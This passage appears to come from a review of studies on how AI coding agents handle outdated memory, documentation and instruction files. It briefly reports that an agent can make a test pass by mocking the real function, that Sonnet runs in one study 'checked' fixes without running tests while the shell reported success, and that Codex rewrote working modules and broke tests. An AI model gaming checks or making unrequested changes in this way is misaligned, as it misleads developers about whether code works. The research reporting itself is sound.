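| Nothing | 46% | 23% | 4.0 |
| A version number and a notice of the update | 50% | – | 3.9 |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation first | 29% | – | 4.0 |
| The same instruction in the task message | 99% | 25% | 3.7 |
| The documentation itself in the system prompt | 54% | – | 3.5 |
| The documentation itself in the task message | 99% | – | 2.9 |
| The service returns what it stored | 79% | – | 4.6 |
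| Instruction to check the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% | 6.5 |

The placement of the instruction mattered as much as its content. When the system prompt told agents to search the documentation, 98% did so in the first task but only 4% in the second, perhaps because having read it once made them more confident. Putting the same words in the task message made every agent search, which helped only if the documentation contained the answer. Even when the experience was still valid, the instruction raised input tokens by 40%.

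When documentation was incomplete, checking the result was the only remedy that worked well, but it took 10.6 model calls per task. Even when the service returned what it had stored, 77 runs failed, and in 59 of them the agent received the wrong result and made no further change.

In a repository, an agent can check the result by running a test, but the test must call the real function. If the agent replaces that function with a mock based on the same outdated belief, the test will pass.

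A simpler remedy may be to record the check along with the call. When Xu and colleagues wrote the first task's history themselves and included a step that checked the result, 84% of agents with outdated experience checked their own work, compared with 30% when the agents had done the first task themselves. Success rose from 46% to 88%. They present this as a warning that handwritten histories hide the problem, rather than as a remedy.

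### Why better search cannot fix this

Semantic retrieval compares only the text of the new task with the text of the record, so a record's score stays the same when the code changes.

In the toy example, the Tokyo record scores 0.95 against the midnight bug and gives the right cause. Suppose the record also says to pass the user's offset from UTC in minutes to the function `to_local`, and a developer later changes the function to take seconds. Following the record, the agent passes 60 for the London user, so the function moves 11:30 p.m. to 11:31 p.m. instead of 12:30 a.m., and the date is still wrong. The record remains the best match in the store, and a better embedding model would only make the system more likely to retrieve it.

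Search also often ranks an outdated version of a fact above the current one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) stored facts that change over time, such as which team an athlete plays for, and asked 468 questions about their current values. Embedding search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions, and BM25 did for 59%. Re-sorting the top two results by date put the current version first for 92.5%. But both versions were still among the top five results for 97% of the questions, and one of the two models that read the results answered less accurately after the re-sorting.

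Overwriting the old fact avoids this if the system recognises that two statements describe the same thing. Matching full names kept the current fact first for 97% of the questions, but only 17% when later statements used short names, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Renamed functions could cause the same problem in a repository.

Cosine similarity doesn't reveal the contradiction either. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) found an average similarity of 0.81 between a fact and its contradiction, and 0.80 between a fact and its restatement. "Port 8000" and "port 8080" are almost the same text. The sample had only 22 contradictions and 32 restatements, and Yadav's company develops a memory system that replaces old facts.

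In both studies, the store contained the newer fact. A repository's store will often lack it, because a developer can change a function without any agent recording the change. Even the newest record would then be outdated, so sorting by date wouldn't help, and the agent would have to read the current code.

### Linking a lesson to its evidence

Lee and colleagues designed their system, WikiTrace, so that an agent can check a lesson before following it. Each lesson links to a summary of why its run succeeded or failed, and to the full trajectory. The agent starts with all the lessons. It is prompted to open the linked files when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails.

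Across the eight sets of tasks, the agent's average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone, and 90.2 with the links added. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, the links cut its failure rate from 6.5% to 4.5%. They increased the cost per task by 17% compared with lessons alone.

The 3.2-point gain from adding links is a little under two standard errors, judging by the variation between the three trials, though WikiTrace scored highest on all eight sets. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to the evidence, but only the WikiTrace agent was prompted to check lessons. On three benchmarks, runs in which the WikiTrace agent opened no linked file also beat the lessons-only agent, by 0.6 to 12.4 points, so some of the benefit may come from the prompt.

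WikiTrace targets lessons that were wrong or misapplied, and it was tested in environments whose rules didn't change. An old trajectory can't show that an interface has changed since. In the calendar case, the trajectory would show `attendees` working, so an agent that checked it would become more confident in the outdated call. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that a memory's link to its source stays correct after a newer record has replaced that source.

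A record about code therefore also needs a link to the current code, which Copilot's citations provide. If the cited lines still support a fact, GitHub has the agent store it again, which refreshes its date.

*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) stores a digital fingerprint of the exact content an agent relied on when it verified a behaviour, then automatically checks whether the current content still matches. In each test, an update changed or withheld content that about 17 of 96 behaviours depended on, and the agent had to find those behaviours. An F1 score of 1 means it found all of them and flagged no others. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median score of 1.00 with fingerprints and 0.27 with ordinary notes. Claude Sonnet 5, the stronger model, scored 1.00 and 0.97, so it gained little from fingerprints.

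In 13 of the 14 sessions with fingerprints, the agent's answer was exactly the list that the memory gave it. The researchers had also supplied complete and correct links between each behaviour and what it depended on. The result shows that fingerprints work when those links are right, but finding them in a real repository may be harder. Coarser links cause false alarms. Linking each behaviour to whole files would have flagged about 88 of the 96 behaviours. *Many Steps into One* (2026) reports a similar problem with discarding every stored program that mentions a changed Python function, because many of those programs still work.

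### When outdated advice does little harm

An outdated procedure doesn't always mislead a model. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave a small model, qwen3:8b, a stored shopping procedure: find the cheapest item in each category and add up the prices. The new tasks broke the procedure's assumptions. In one, a $5 discount on a more expensive pair of items made the best total $7, while the old procedure would give $8. The model made none of the predicted errors in 32 runs.

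About half of those runs combined an unsuitable memory with a task on which the predicted error was possible, and Cao ran each combination once. If the procedure misled the model one time in ten, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of seeing no errors in these runs. In an earlier pilot, the model chose a $36.80 purchase with memory and the correct $20 one without it, and follow-up tests didn't explain why. Still, the prompt contained every fact the model needed, so the lack of errors fits the 99% success that Xu and colleagues' agents achieved with the documentation in the task message.

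The closest evidence from repositories concerns instruction files, which developers write for agents to read in every session and which go out of date in the same way as records of past tasks. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated lines from real projects and had Claude Code fix 22 bugs with each line left alone, corrected or removed. One line gave a test command for a folder that the developers had moved, and agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests, but the shell reported success because the agent had piped the output through another command.

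The agents still fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs, the same number as with the corrected line. Sonnet made about two extra tool calls with the outdated line. These bugs were easy for the agents, so a check that tests nothing might do more harm on harder ones. The agents did not correct an instruction file in any of the study's 732 runs, so the same problem would remain in the next session.

Outdated conventions do more damage because they cause no immediate error. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects whose instruction file asked for one convention, such as `print`, while the code used another, such as logging. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex also changed working modules to fit the file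 in 20 of its 80 runs, and these changes broke the project's original tests 17 times.

Following the file can be correct, because a team may write a new rule before it updates the old code, and the agent can't tell which source is out of date. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's instructions saying that existing code takes precedence, 91.4% of choices followed the code and the rewrites stopped. A memory system could put a similar sentence above the records it retrieves. That might help when the agent has already read the current code, but not when a change in a file the agent never opens has altered what a number means.
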